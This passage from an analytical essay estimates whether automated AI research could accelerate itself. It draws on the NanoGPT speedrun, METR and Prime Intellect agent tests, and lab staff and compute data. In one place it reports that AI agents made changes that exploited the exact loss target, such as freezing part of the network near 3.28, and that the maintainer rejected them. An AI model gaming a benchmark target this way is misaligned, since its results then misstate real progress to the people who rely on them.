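As a direct test, Millidge proposed training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) did something close to this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest collection was OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the wider web. They trained combinations of recipes and collections with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

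With the largest budget, newer data raised efficiency 12-fold (1.51-fold a year) and newer recipes raised it 3.7-fold (1.24-fold a year). The small gain from recipes fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that changes since the first transformers have added little, at least in small models.

Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. In terms of compute, however, the gains overlap. Multiplying them gives 44-fold, but upgrading recipe and data together gave only about 15-fold over the six years (1.57-fold a year). That is about a third of the product, much as in the experiments with separate components.

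The 12-fold gain from data is also far above the threefold limit that Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature. They based that limit on Li and colleagues (2024), who found that most common web collections were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, but who also claimed a tenfold gain for their own new collection. The choice of test probably matters too. In Patel and Han's experiment, a collection called the Pile did worse than the older OpenWebText, although it added scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions. The benchmark questions are in ordinary English, and a programming test might have ranked the Pile higher.

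Patel and Han think their result may exaggerate the importance of data for the largest models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many changes to model design also save no compute in a small run, but make it possible to use more compute by preventing failures in very large runs or reducing memory use.

If data is the main source of progress, a shortage of training compute might hold back automated research less than the transformer's history suggests. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, observes that AI systems could test many improvements to data by trial and error. But most of the newer collections in the experiment are selections from the same web archive, and developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so much by filtering it. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic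 data, which might add to that stock.

Neither group tested post-training, where new methods and new data are especially hard to separate. Millidge counts reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers among the few major algorithmic advances, but it also depends on suitable tasks. The people who write those tasks are part of research effort, but a count of researchers or published authors would omit most of them. Millidge guesses, without firm figures, that spending on such data grows threefold to fourfold a year. If all research effort grew at that rate, the shortcut would give an r of 0.8 to 1.0 for threefold yearly progress and 1.7 to 2.1 for tenfold.

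## The NanoGPT speedrun: what each further gain costs people and AI agents

Laboratories rarely disclose how long an improvement took to find, but some evidence is available from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. Everyone who sets a record publishes the code, and METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, has asked two of the most successful contributors how many hours they spent.

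The task is to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2, and must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The chips, the text and the target stay the same, but contestants can change the network design, the training method and the software.

### Where the 31-fold gain came from

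Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. In April 2026, METR published a classification of these records, made with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The table breaks down the gain by where the ideas came from.

| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | FlexAttention, a faster way to run part of the network | 6.7-fold |
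| Adapted from earlier work with significant changes | Skip connections, borrowed from a 2015 image network | 3.0-fold |
| Invented in the contest | Muon, a rule for updating the parameters | 1.6-fold |

Most of the first 20 records applied techniques already known elsewhere, and Muon was the only invention among them. A third of the later records were inventions.

METR also graded each idea by depth, from "shallow" (such as changing a setting) to "breakthrough" (new research that others widely adopted). Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster, while deeper ones added a 1.5-fold gain. But a shallow change can depend on deep work by somebody else. Switching to FlexAttention made training 30 per cent faster with little effort because the library's developers had already done the hard part. As with Stockfish, outside research contributed to the record but wasn't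 counted as effort.

### Fewer operations or faster software?

Training can get faster because it needs fewer arithmetic operations or because the chips perform them more quickly. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, separated the two effects by asking AI models to estimate how many operations each record run used. Nearly all of the speed-up came from using fewer operations. Everything else, such as better use of the chips, made training only about 1.1 times faster over the whole contest.

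That seems low compared with *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a 2025 post that attributes about 9 of the 28 seconds saved to engineering changes. Both accounts could be right, because 9 seconds is only about 5 per cent of a run of two to three minutes. But those three months would then account for about half of Gundlach's total for two years.

The contest may also have started too late to capture most software gains, since its first program already used fast, modern code. Gundlach therefore compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2 model in 2019, about $43,000 to $50,000, with the $672 cost of a 2024 replication. Chips had become about ten times cheaper per operation, and the replication used about a third as many operations. After accounting for both changes, the remaining gain from software is a little over twofold. Because the inputs are rough, the true figure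 could be close to nothing or several times larger.

Gundlach's main estimate is that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 a year. He spreads the contest's gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026 because he takes the starting program to represent the methods behind GPT-2. During the contest itself, the number fell by a factor of more than six a year, because contestants could quickly add techniques that researchers had developed since 2019. The longer period gives a better idea of how fast the field found those techniques.

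The rate of 1.6-fold a year is close to what the experiments with old and new network designs imply for small models. It excludes gains from better data, because the contest keeps the text fixed. Gundlach estimates that better data, together with better choices about how much of it to use, would multiply the total gain by another factor of ten and raise the rate to about 2.2-fold a year. He attributes much of this to how developers use data rather than to its quality. GPT-2's developers probably trained it on the same text about ten times, and might have trained it far more efficiently on a larger collection of similar quality.

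### The price of 1 per cent

In July 2026 METR estimated how much human labour these gains took. It interviewed two contributors, who had set 25 records between them and gave their hours for six. Those six records took 142 hours and made training 9.8 per cent faster in total, or about 14 hours for each 1 per cent.

METR also had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The estimates came to 10 hours per 1 per cent gain. The model's total was too low for the six records with human answers, so METR multiplied all the estimates by 1.58 and got 16 hours. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

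The second method adds less confirmation than it seems to, because its correction comes from the same six records. METR's 95 per cent interval for the correction factor, 1.07 to 2.62, would put the price anywhere between about $1,600 and $3,900. The price also leaves out some of the work. According to METR's interview notes, one contributor spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, and he didn't assign those hours to any record. Spread over his 18 records, that would be about 28 hours each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. METR's own summary mentions only "several days" of such work. The price doesn't include the work of people who tried but never set a record, either.

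Doubling the speed takes about 70 gains of 1 per cent, because the gains compound (1.01^69.7 = 2). If each gain still costs $2,500, the total is about $174,000, for some 1,100 hours of work. This roughly matches progress since January 2025, in which contributors cut the training time by 57 per cent, or 1.2 doublings of speed, with work that METR values at about $200,000.

### Is the price rising?

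Before January 2025, a gain of 1 per cent cost about $200, so a doubling cost about $14,000. The price has since risen about twelvefold. Early contestants mostly used ideas that other people had paid to develop, so this rise does not measure how quickly ideas get harder to find.

In the later period, which should be more informative, METR finds that the cost of a 1 per cent gain stayed about the same while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. A constant cost means that β, which describes how fast ideas get harder to find in the law of motion, is about zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

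These data couldn't have shown a moderate increase anyway. If β were 0.48, as in Stockfish, the time needed for each 1 per cent gain would rise by about 40 per cent with each doubling of speed, and the later period covers only about one doubling. Among the six records with answers from contributors, that time ranges from 4 hours to 53. The average falls from 20 hours for the three earlier records to 13 for the three later ones, but this is very weak evidence of a decline with so few records. The AI model's estimates cover many more records, but they agree only weakly with what the contributors reported.

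The hours needed for each 1 per cent gain may also have stayed steady because two changes cancelled out: contributors told METR that the remaining ideas were harder to find, but that their tools and intuition had improved. The later records still depend to some extent on outside research. Muon accounts for most of the gain from invented ideas before 2025, which leaves only about 1.3-fold for the inventions since, out of a total gain of 2.3-fold. Claude's estimates suggest that an invented change takes about eight times as many hours per 1 per cent gain as an imported one, so the hours needed could rise sharply if contestants run out of ideas to import.

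All this makes the contest a poor source for r, the number of doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative effort. We can get almost any value by changing how much earlier work we include. METR values all the work up to April 2026 at about $250,000. Another $2,500 would add 1 per cent to that total and 1 per cent to the speed, which gives an r of 1, exactly at the threshold. But if we also count, say, $1 million of outside research, $2,500 adds 0.2 per cent to the total, and r becomes 5.

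### The budget at which people overtake agents

METR mainly wanted the human cost as a benchmark for AI agents. It gives an agent the current program and a budget, and records how much faster training gets as the agent spends more. Agents tend to make good progress at first and then slow down. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person would have achieved the same gain as the agent. Agents are more cost-effective than people up to that budget, but less so beyond it.

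METR started six models from record 78, which trained in 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to about $10,000 over five days, including chip costs. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but their gains came from lucky runs and disappeared when METR retested the final programs. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

Because the human price is uncertain, METR repeated the calculation with a lower and a higher price for the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Dividing each horizon by the assumed price gives the speed-up the agent had reached at that budget.

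| Human price of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Speed-up by then | GPT-5.5: horizon | Speed-up by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

Opus 4.8 found almost all of its gain in the first $3,300. (The $14,400 horizon is more than METR spent, so using it assumes the agent would find nothing further.) GPT-5.5 levelled off even earlier. These gains equal one or two typical human records, and the contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50 to 60 per cent of the speed-up. He rejected changes that worked only because they exploited the exact target, such as freezing part of the network when the loss had almost reached 3.28.

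Each curve comes from a single run, so the ranking of the two models could easily be luck. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, because the agents always had 32 chips and spent 70 to 90 per cent of the money on experiments. The same gains would cost less with cheaper experiments, but METR doubts that the agents would find more of them. The starting program may have put the agents at a disadvantage, because it already contained improvements made with the help of other AI agents.

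### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests why an agent that beats a person on a budget of $1,000 may not produce a hundred times the gain from a hundred runs. The paper compares improvements to apples on a tree. A person picks slowly but can reach every apple, while an agent is like a robot that picks faster but can reach only the low branches.

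Let q be the share of apples within the robot's reach, x the spending on people and y the spending on robots. People find unpicked apples at rate h per dollar and robots at rate a. The share of apples still on the tree is then

q · e^(−h·x − a·y) + (1 − q) · e^(−h·x)

The first term represents the low apples, which both can pick, and the second represents the high ones. The second term doesn't change, however large y becomes.

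Suppose 30 per cent of the apples are within the robot's reach, people pick 1 per cent of the remaining apples for each $1,000, and the robot picks low apples ten times as fast for the same money. The first $13,500 spent on the robot then clears about 22 per cent of the tree, which would cost about $25,000 with people. At that point an extra dollar picks as many apples with either, so a laboratory should switch to people. Another $13,500 spent on the robot would pick only about a quarter as many apples as the first. The expenditure horizon is the spending at which people working alone would catch up with the robot working alone, which here is about $34,000.

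When people take over again, each dollar still removes the same percentage of the remaining apples as before. The robot has produced a one-time gain without changing the later rate of progress. In the usual models of AI research, by contrast, better AI speeds up research permanently, either by making people more productive or by acting as additional researchers. These models describe the state of the software with one number, A, but two programs with the same A can have very different numbers of easy improvements left. Cunningham and Shetty show that in their model the elasticity of progress with respect to human effort is constant, as in the law of motion, while for agents it declines as they work. Counting agents as people in research effort E would therefore overstate their contribution.

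Self-sustaining acceleration is still possible in an extended version of the model, where the apples make the next robot taller, so it can reach new branches. Progress then continues without human help if the apples just above the robot's reach are dense enough that picking them adds more to the next robot's height than the last step did. Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept, and nobody has measured how dense the apples are.

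Their evidence that agents find only shallow ideas is mostly descriptive. Two of the agents' contributions to the speedrun, which replaced slow loops with library calls and merged two chip operations, gained about 1 per cent each. In a similar exercise by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, mostly adjustments to settings, which together made training about 11 per cent faster. But when METR classified the speedrun records, it found that the four credited to agents by April 2026 looked much like recent human ones, so they're weak evidence that agents' ideas are shallower.

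### Newer agents get further

The AI company Prime Intellect has run larger tests on a different track of the contest, where contestants try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible and can change only the update rule and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs. Opus got down to 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. But both agents depended on ideas from human records, and when Prime Intellect required them to try only new ideas, they made no progress.

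In August 2026 Prime Intellect tested 18 models without internet access. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human claim was 2,600. The company's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, which closes 82 per cent of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54 per cent, Opus 4.8 39 per cent and GPT-5.5 8 per cent.

Fable 5 saved 280 steps in its first day and another 284 over the following week or so. Its pace fell steeply, as the apple-picking model predicts, but it didn't stop making progress as METR's agents did. Either Fable 5, a newer model, can find harder improvements, or there were more easy ones left. The second explanation must account for some of the difference, because Prime Intellect's agents started from a program without the latest human improvements, while METR's started near the record. Fable 5's best ideas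 also resembled published ones, so it may have remembered some of them from training.

Prime Intellect was surprised that no run produced a fundamentally new method. The stronger models had much the same ideas as the weaker ones but tested them better. They repeated experiments when a result was unclear, returned to ideas that had failed under earlier settings, and removed components that no longer helped. In the apple-picking model, this better experimental practice let the robot reach higher. The ranking of the middle models is less reliable, because two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after a day and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising run of each.

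Results on the original track are more modest. *NanoGPT-Bench*, a test by the AI company Intology, found that coding agents recovered 9.3 per cent of the progress people had made. The agents spent most of their computing power on tuning settings, and often avoided changing the algorithm even when they had ideas for doing so. A system from another company, Recursive, beat the human record, cutting the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*. At METR's price, that gain of nearly 3 per cent would cost about $7,000 in human labour.

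### What a two-minute training run can tell us about frontier research

Improvements in a contest with a fixed target must end at some point. BestHub describes Recursive's gain as 18 per cent of the remaining distance to the limit set by the hardware, which would put that limit at about 67 seconds. A design that needs fewer operations might lower that limit, but otherwise no amount of money could double the speed again. Gundlach also expects gains in the contest to level off, though he thinks efficiency could still improve by several orders of magnitude if the rules allowed larger changes to the design. As in chess, costs could rise in such a narrow task without rising across the whole field.

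Some of the gains carry over to larger models. Developers have used Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, and Gundlach finds that the speedrun's improvements save nearly as much in a model of 1.5 billion parameters as in the small one. But Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has warned that some of the tricks probably won't scale. Although a gain of 1 per cent earns the same credit in the contest whether a person or an agent finds it, the maintainer told METR that the agents' changes were "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models, while people more often contributed changes to the design.

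None of the speedrun's methods is clearly scale-dependent, as the transformer is. Finding a scale-dependent method would require experiments at several sizes, but the contest rewards success at only one.

Experiments in the speedrun are also quick and cheap. A full training run takes less than two minutes, and the two contributors METR interviewed each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records. One said the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". At a frontier laboratory, testing whether a new training method works at full scale can cost millions of dollars in computing. An agent that needs hundreds of attempts to find a small gain would be much less useful there, unless small experiments reliably predicted the results of large ones.

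## Frontier laboratories: staff, experiment compute and how far one replaces the other

Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, spend most of their research money on people and computing power. AI systems that did research would add to a laboratory's labour but not to its stock of chips. How much they could speed up progress therefore depends on how much compute research needs and whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Most of the data come from journalists and, since January 2026, from a few companies that have published their accounts to sell shares.

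### Staff

*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that the number of employees grows 2-fold a year at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at Google DeepMind. It also reports that Epoch AI's counts imply growth of 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and 3-fold at Anthropic. Epoch AI relies on press reports and company statements, and market research firms often give higher numbers without publishing their methods. Growth was already fast early on, when The Information reported that Anthropic had gone from 85 employees to 300 in a single year, and OpenAI from 375 to 770.

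These counts include employees who are not researchers. Epoch AI's counts come from its *AI companies* database, which covers all full-time staff but leaves out part-time data contractors. According to Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026), OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of the year as it tried to sell more to businesses. If a company hires salespeople faster than researchers, the growth in its headcount overstates the growth in research effort, which makes the estimate of r too low.

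Headcount also leaves out AI labour. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling about once a month in 2026. The omission hardly affects estimates based on data up to 2024, but headcount alone is a poor measure of labour for later years.

### Compute, and how little of it goes to final training runs

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic reported $8.95 billion in compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*.

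These totals include the cost of serving customers, so compute for research may be growing more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and was on course to spend about $9 billion in 2025, 1.8 times as much. Each dollar also bought more computing power as chips improved.

Very little of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on training and research in 2024 went to the training runs that produced released models. Epoch AI estimated the total from press reports that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training and recorded another $1 billion for research. Because OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years in its accounts, Epoch AI assumed a two-year period and counted $2 billion for 2024.

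It then estimated the cost of the final runs. GPT-4.5, the largest, probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At about $2 per chip-hour, the middle of those ranges comes to nearly $400 million. All the final runs together cost about $500 million, or roughly 10 per cent of the total. The accounting assumption makes little difference, since the share would be about 12 per cent if OpenAI had spread the research cost over one year and about 8 per cent if over three.

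Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same estimate for two Chinese companies that had published accounts before listing in Hong Kong. Final runs took 12.3 per cent of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training might have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to about 12 per cent, but that is too low, because the total still includes spending on experiments for those models.

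Followers might spend a larger share on final runs than leaders do, since they can copy what has worked for the leaders and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this hypothesis and Z.ai doesn't, but Denain and Wu don't think three companies are enough to test it.

The other 80 to 90 per cent of the money pays for experiments at various scales, generating training data, and models that are never released. This work's share of the computation is probably smaller, because chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a long training run. Still, a laboratory's research clearly uses a lot of compute, so an estimate of r that counts only staff leaves out a large part of the research effort.

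### An estimate of r from OpenAI's growth

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the growth of OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. In log points a year, their figures were:

- 0.85 for staff, or 2.3-fold growth.
- 1.3 for compute, or 3.7-fold growth.
- 1.1 for the training efficiency of language models in general, or threefold growth.

If staff are the only input, the growth-ratio shortcut gives an r of 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3, which is above the threshold of 1.

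To include compute, we can write research effort as

E = K^ε · L^(1−ε)

where K is experiment compute, L is labour, and ε is the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. With ε at two thirds, the central value that Ho and Whitfill chose, effort grew by

(2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) = 1.15 log points a year

so r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. That is only slightly below the threshold.

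But r now describes what happens when both inputs grow, and in a software-only feedback loop only labour does. Suppose again that AI systems do all the research, so that L is proportional to A. If K stays fixed, the law of motion becomes

growth rate of A = constant · A^((1−ε)·λ − β)

and progress speeds up only if (1 − ε) · r is above 1. With ε at two thirds, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26 per cent, so r would have to exceed 3. Ho and Whitfill's figures give 0.96/3, or 0.32. If λ is 0.6, each doubling of efficiency would then take about a third longer than the one before, and the tenth would take about 14 times as long as the first.

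Like the chess estimate, this result leaves out research done elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has grown more slowly than research at the laboratories, so including it would raise r. But the loop would reach the threshold only if total research effort were growing by less than about 44 per cent a year. The figure for compute may also be too high. If OpenAI's research compute grew only 1.8-fold a year, as its spending apparently did from 2024 to 2025, r would be 1.6 and the loop 0.54. However, part of the 1.1 may come from larger training runs rather than from research, which would lower r.

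Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort by the number of papers on language processing. This gave a higher r, with a 90 per cent interval entirely above 1, but allowing for fixed compute again brought the central estimate below the threshold.

### How much weight should compute have?

The two-thirds weight on compute is Ho and Whitfill's average of two estimates based on OpenAI's budget. In 2024 the company spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which makes compute 59 per cent of the total. Leaving out staff who don't do research, adding stock-based pay and using a broader definition of research raises compute's share to about 75 per cent.

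Data from other companies suggest similar weights. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, so compute made up 75 per cent of the total. For Z.ai, compute's share was 72 per cent in the first half of the year. For Anthropic it was at least 59 per cent, since its staff figure includes some other costs. All three staff figures also include people who don't work on research, so compute's true share could be higher.

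Budget shares equal elasticities only if laboratories can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. A laboratory that can't find good researchers fast enough will spend its money on chips, even if another researcher would be worth more. The two-thirds weight on compute would then be too high, and the loop would be stronger than 0.32.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, chose the weight differently. They used national statistics for the American research services industry, where about 80 per cent of the value produced goes to employees, and assigned the other 20 per cent to compute. With that weight, a doubling of compute every two years contributes only one doubling of output every ten years. They found that AI papers and patents had grown at that rate, but that performance on benchmarks had grown much faster, doubling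 every 2.5 to 3 years. The bigger problem for our purpose is that the research services industry has little in common with a laboratory that spends more on chips than on staff.

In their vision study, Besiroglu and colleagues compared projects by their compute and their teams, and estimated a weight of 34 to 37 per cent for compute. Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar figure in early 2025. From some poll questions and his own guesses, he concluded that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly once they had adapted. This implies an ε of 0.4, since 10^0.4 is about 2.5.

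The table applies different weights to the growth of OpenAI's inputs. The last column replaces the threefold yearly gain in efficiency with Ho's later best guess of tenfold.

| Weight on compute (ε) | r | Loop with fixed compute, (1 − ε) · r | The same, if efficiency grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 0.94 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.07 | 0.64 | 1.3 |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

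The weight given to compute has little effect on r, because compute and staff have both grown fast, but it has a large effect on whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. Even tenfold yearly progress isn't enough to sustain the loop at a weight of two thirds, though it is at 0.4.

Greenblatt's growth figures were more favourable than those in the table. He estimated that efficiency grew 3- to 4-fold a year and compute fourfold. He estimated that quality-adjusted labour grew twofold, which he reduced to 1.6-fold to allow for crowding. His first calculation contained an error, and the corrected version, which he accepted, gives about 0.9 for the loop if efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year and almost exactly 1 if it grows fourfold. The 0.9 figure assumes that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times more slowly. If they would work three times more slowly, it drops to 0.7.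 He thought there was about an even chance that self-sustaining acceleration was feasible.

### When labour can't make up for missing chips

All these calculations assume that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. With a Cobb-Douglas function, a million times as many researchers on the same chips would get much more done than a thousand times as many. In reality, the larger group might get little more done, because it would be waiting for the same experiments to finish.

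Economists allow for this with a constant-elasticity function:

E = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can replace any amount of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits how much more of the other can raise output. The Cobb-Douglas function is the case where σ equals 1.

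Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated σ at 0.7 to 0.8 for research across the American economy from 1968 to 2019, using patent applications as the measure of output. Research capital grew 3.4 per cent a year over that period and research labour 2.1 per cent, but after allowing for changes in the productivity of each, they conclude that capital was still the scarcer input. In their view, finding ideas takes ever more equipment, although the ideas themselves have not become harder to find.

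To see what a σ of 0.7 would mean for a laboratory, give the inputs equal weight and set both to 1 at the start. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is then −0.43, so the labour term shrinks as L grows and disappears when labour is unlimited. What remains is

E = 0.5^(−2.33) = 5.0

However many AI researchers the laboratory runs, research effort can rise only fivefold. The table shows how quickly it approaches this ceiling.

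| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | no ceiling |

With ten times the labour, the rows differ modestly, by an amount that would be hard to detect in real data, but with a thousand times the labour the difference decides the outcome. The ceiling more than triples when σ rises from 0.7 to 0.8. With σ at 0.7 and a weight of two thirds on compute, the ceiling falls to 2.6.

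If λ is 1, a fivefold increase in effort would initially raise progress from threefold a year to over 200-fold a year. But once effort reached its ceiling, nothing would offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With r at about 1, the pace would fall back to threefold a year after little more than two doublings of efficiency.

Growiec and colleagues' range is a weak guide to AI, though. They calculate the stock of research capital from national investment figures, which cover everything from telescopes to computers, and that stock grew by a few per cent a year. They give no separate estimate for experiment compute.

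### What relative prices reveal

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ directly for AI laboratories. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024.

Their method relies on the fact that compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers. A laboratory that wants to get the most from its budget should respond by using more compute per person, and the strength of its response depends on how easily one input replaces the other:

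ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute)

Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If laboratories then use 1.6 times as much compute per person, σ is about 0.7, because 2^0.7 is about 1.6. If they use four times as much, σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation and estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If that estimate is right, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and self-sustaining acceleration would require only that r exceed 1.

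In another version, the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of the latest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. An operation has become cheaper since 2014, but a near-frontier experiment has become more expensive because the models have grown so much. Adding training compute to the equation to account for this changed the estimate of σ to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically compatible with zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

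Laboratories have devoted a growing share of their budgets to compute, which can support opposite conclusions about whether compute and labour can replace each other. If compute is getting cheaper, laboratories appear to be choosing it over labour as the cheaper input. If experiments are getting more expensive, laboratories appear to have to pay for them because labour cannot replace them.

I don't think the second estimate is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute. They set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, and the number of frontier experiments never changes. The regression can only measure whether staff numbers moved with relative prices at a given level of training compute, which they hardly did. Whitfill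 and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot.

The one-third ratio is doubtful in any case. The training figures cover released models, whose final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. By that measure, everything else cost about nine times as much as the final runs, rather than a third as much. If the ratio were off by the same factor throughout, the estimate of σ wouldn't change, but nobody has shown that it was.

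The higher estimate is also less secure than its standard error suggests. With data from 2020 onwards it falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. With a different calculation of compute prices it falls to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in all these checks, but an estimate of 0.89 would make staff and compute complements rather than substitutes.

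A general rise in researchers' productivity might have pushed up both wages and the use of compute, so they also used local wages for skilled workers as an instrument. These wages affect what a laboratory pays but probably not how its research works. The estimates hardly changed, at 2.77 and 0.13. But the instrument can't correct for the missing data on research compute, and four companies in one decade provide little variation. Laboratories may also not be free to adjust their inputs as the method assumes, for the same reason that budget shares may be a poor guide to elasticities.

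### Ways around the bottleneck

Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks self-sustaining acceleration is more likely than not even if σ is 1. He and others have suggested several reasons why a fixed stock of chips may be less of a constraint than these models imply.

The most important is that better software may make experiments cheaper. If each doubling of A halves the compute that an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Both inputs then grow with A, and the law of motion becomes

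growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · F(A·K, A·L)^λ = θ · A^(λ−β) · F(K, L)^λ

where F is the constant-elasticity function. Since A multiplies both inputs, it comes out of the function and σ no longer matters. Progress speeds up whenever r is above 1, even if compute and labour can't replace each other at all.

Whether better software eases a shortage of experiment compute depends on which experiments researchers need. Whitfill and Wu assume that better software raises the effective size of the latest models and of the experiments in the same proportion, so it would not help if ideas have to be tested on something close to the latest model. A laboratory could avoid this problem by keeping its models at a fixed level of ability for a while and reproducing that level with less and less compute. It might also become more efficient at running AI researchers than at running experiments. If researchers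 and experiments are complements, the slower of these two improvements would limit the rate of progress.

Cheaper experiments also weaken the evidence that compute and labour are substitutes. If software has made each unit of research compute more useful, the effective price of compute has fallen faster than chip rental prices have. That would mean laboratories shifted towards compute in response to a larger price change, which implies a σ below 2.58. It would therefore be inconsistent to rely on both the 2.58 estimate and the argument from cheaper experiments.

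Researchers could also learn more from small experiments. If they could predict full-scale results from tests a thousandth of the size, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed gain of this kind would raise the pace of progress once, without changing whether progress accelerates. To keep removing the compute bottleneck, AI systems would have to keep getting better at predicting full-scale results.

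AI researchers may also be faster or more capable than the people they replace, not just more numerous. Companies can't hire a version of their best researcher who thinks 50 times as fast, so we can't infer from past spending how much compute such a researcher would save. Better judgement about which experiments to run seems the most plausible substitute for chips. Ho and Whitfill are unsure which way this moves the estimate, because the returns to intelligence could be very high, but intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than the efficiency figures used to calculate r.

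They also point out that the usual model overstates what large numbers of researchers can achieve. It implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though some experiments can't start until others have finished. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits what additional research can achieve at any moment. This version is more realistic but harder to estimate from the available data.

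### Giving researchers different amounts of compute

Existing records can't settle the value of σ, so Ho and Whitfill propose experiments. A laboratory could randomly assign compute budgets to groups of researchers and measure how much each group improves its software. Random assignment would remove a problem with company data, where promising projects may attract both better people and more chips. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to measure σ.

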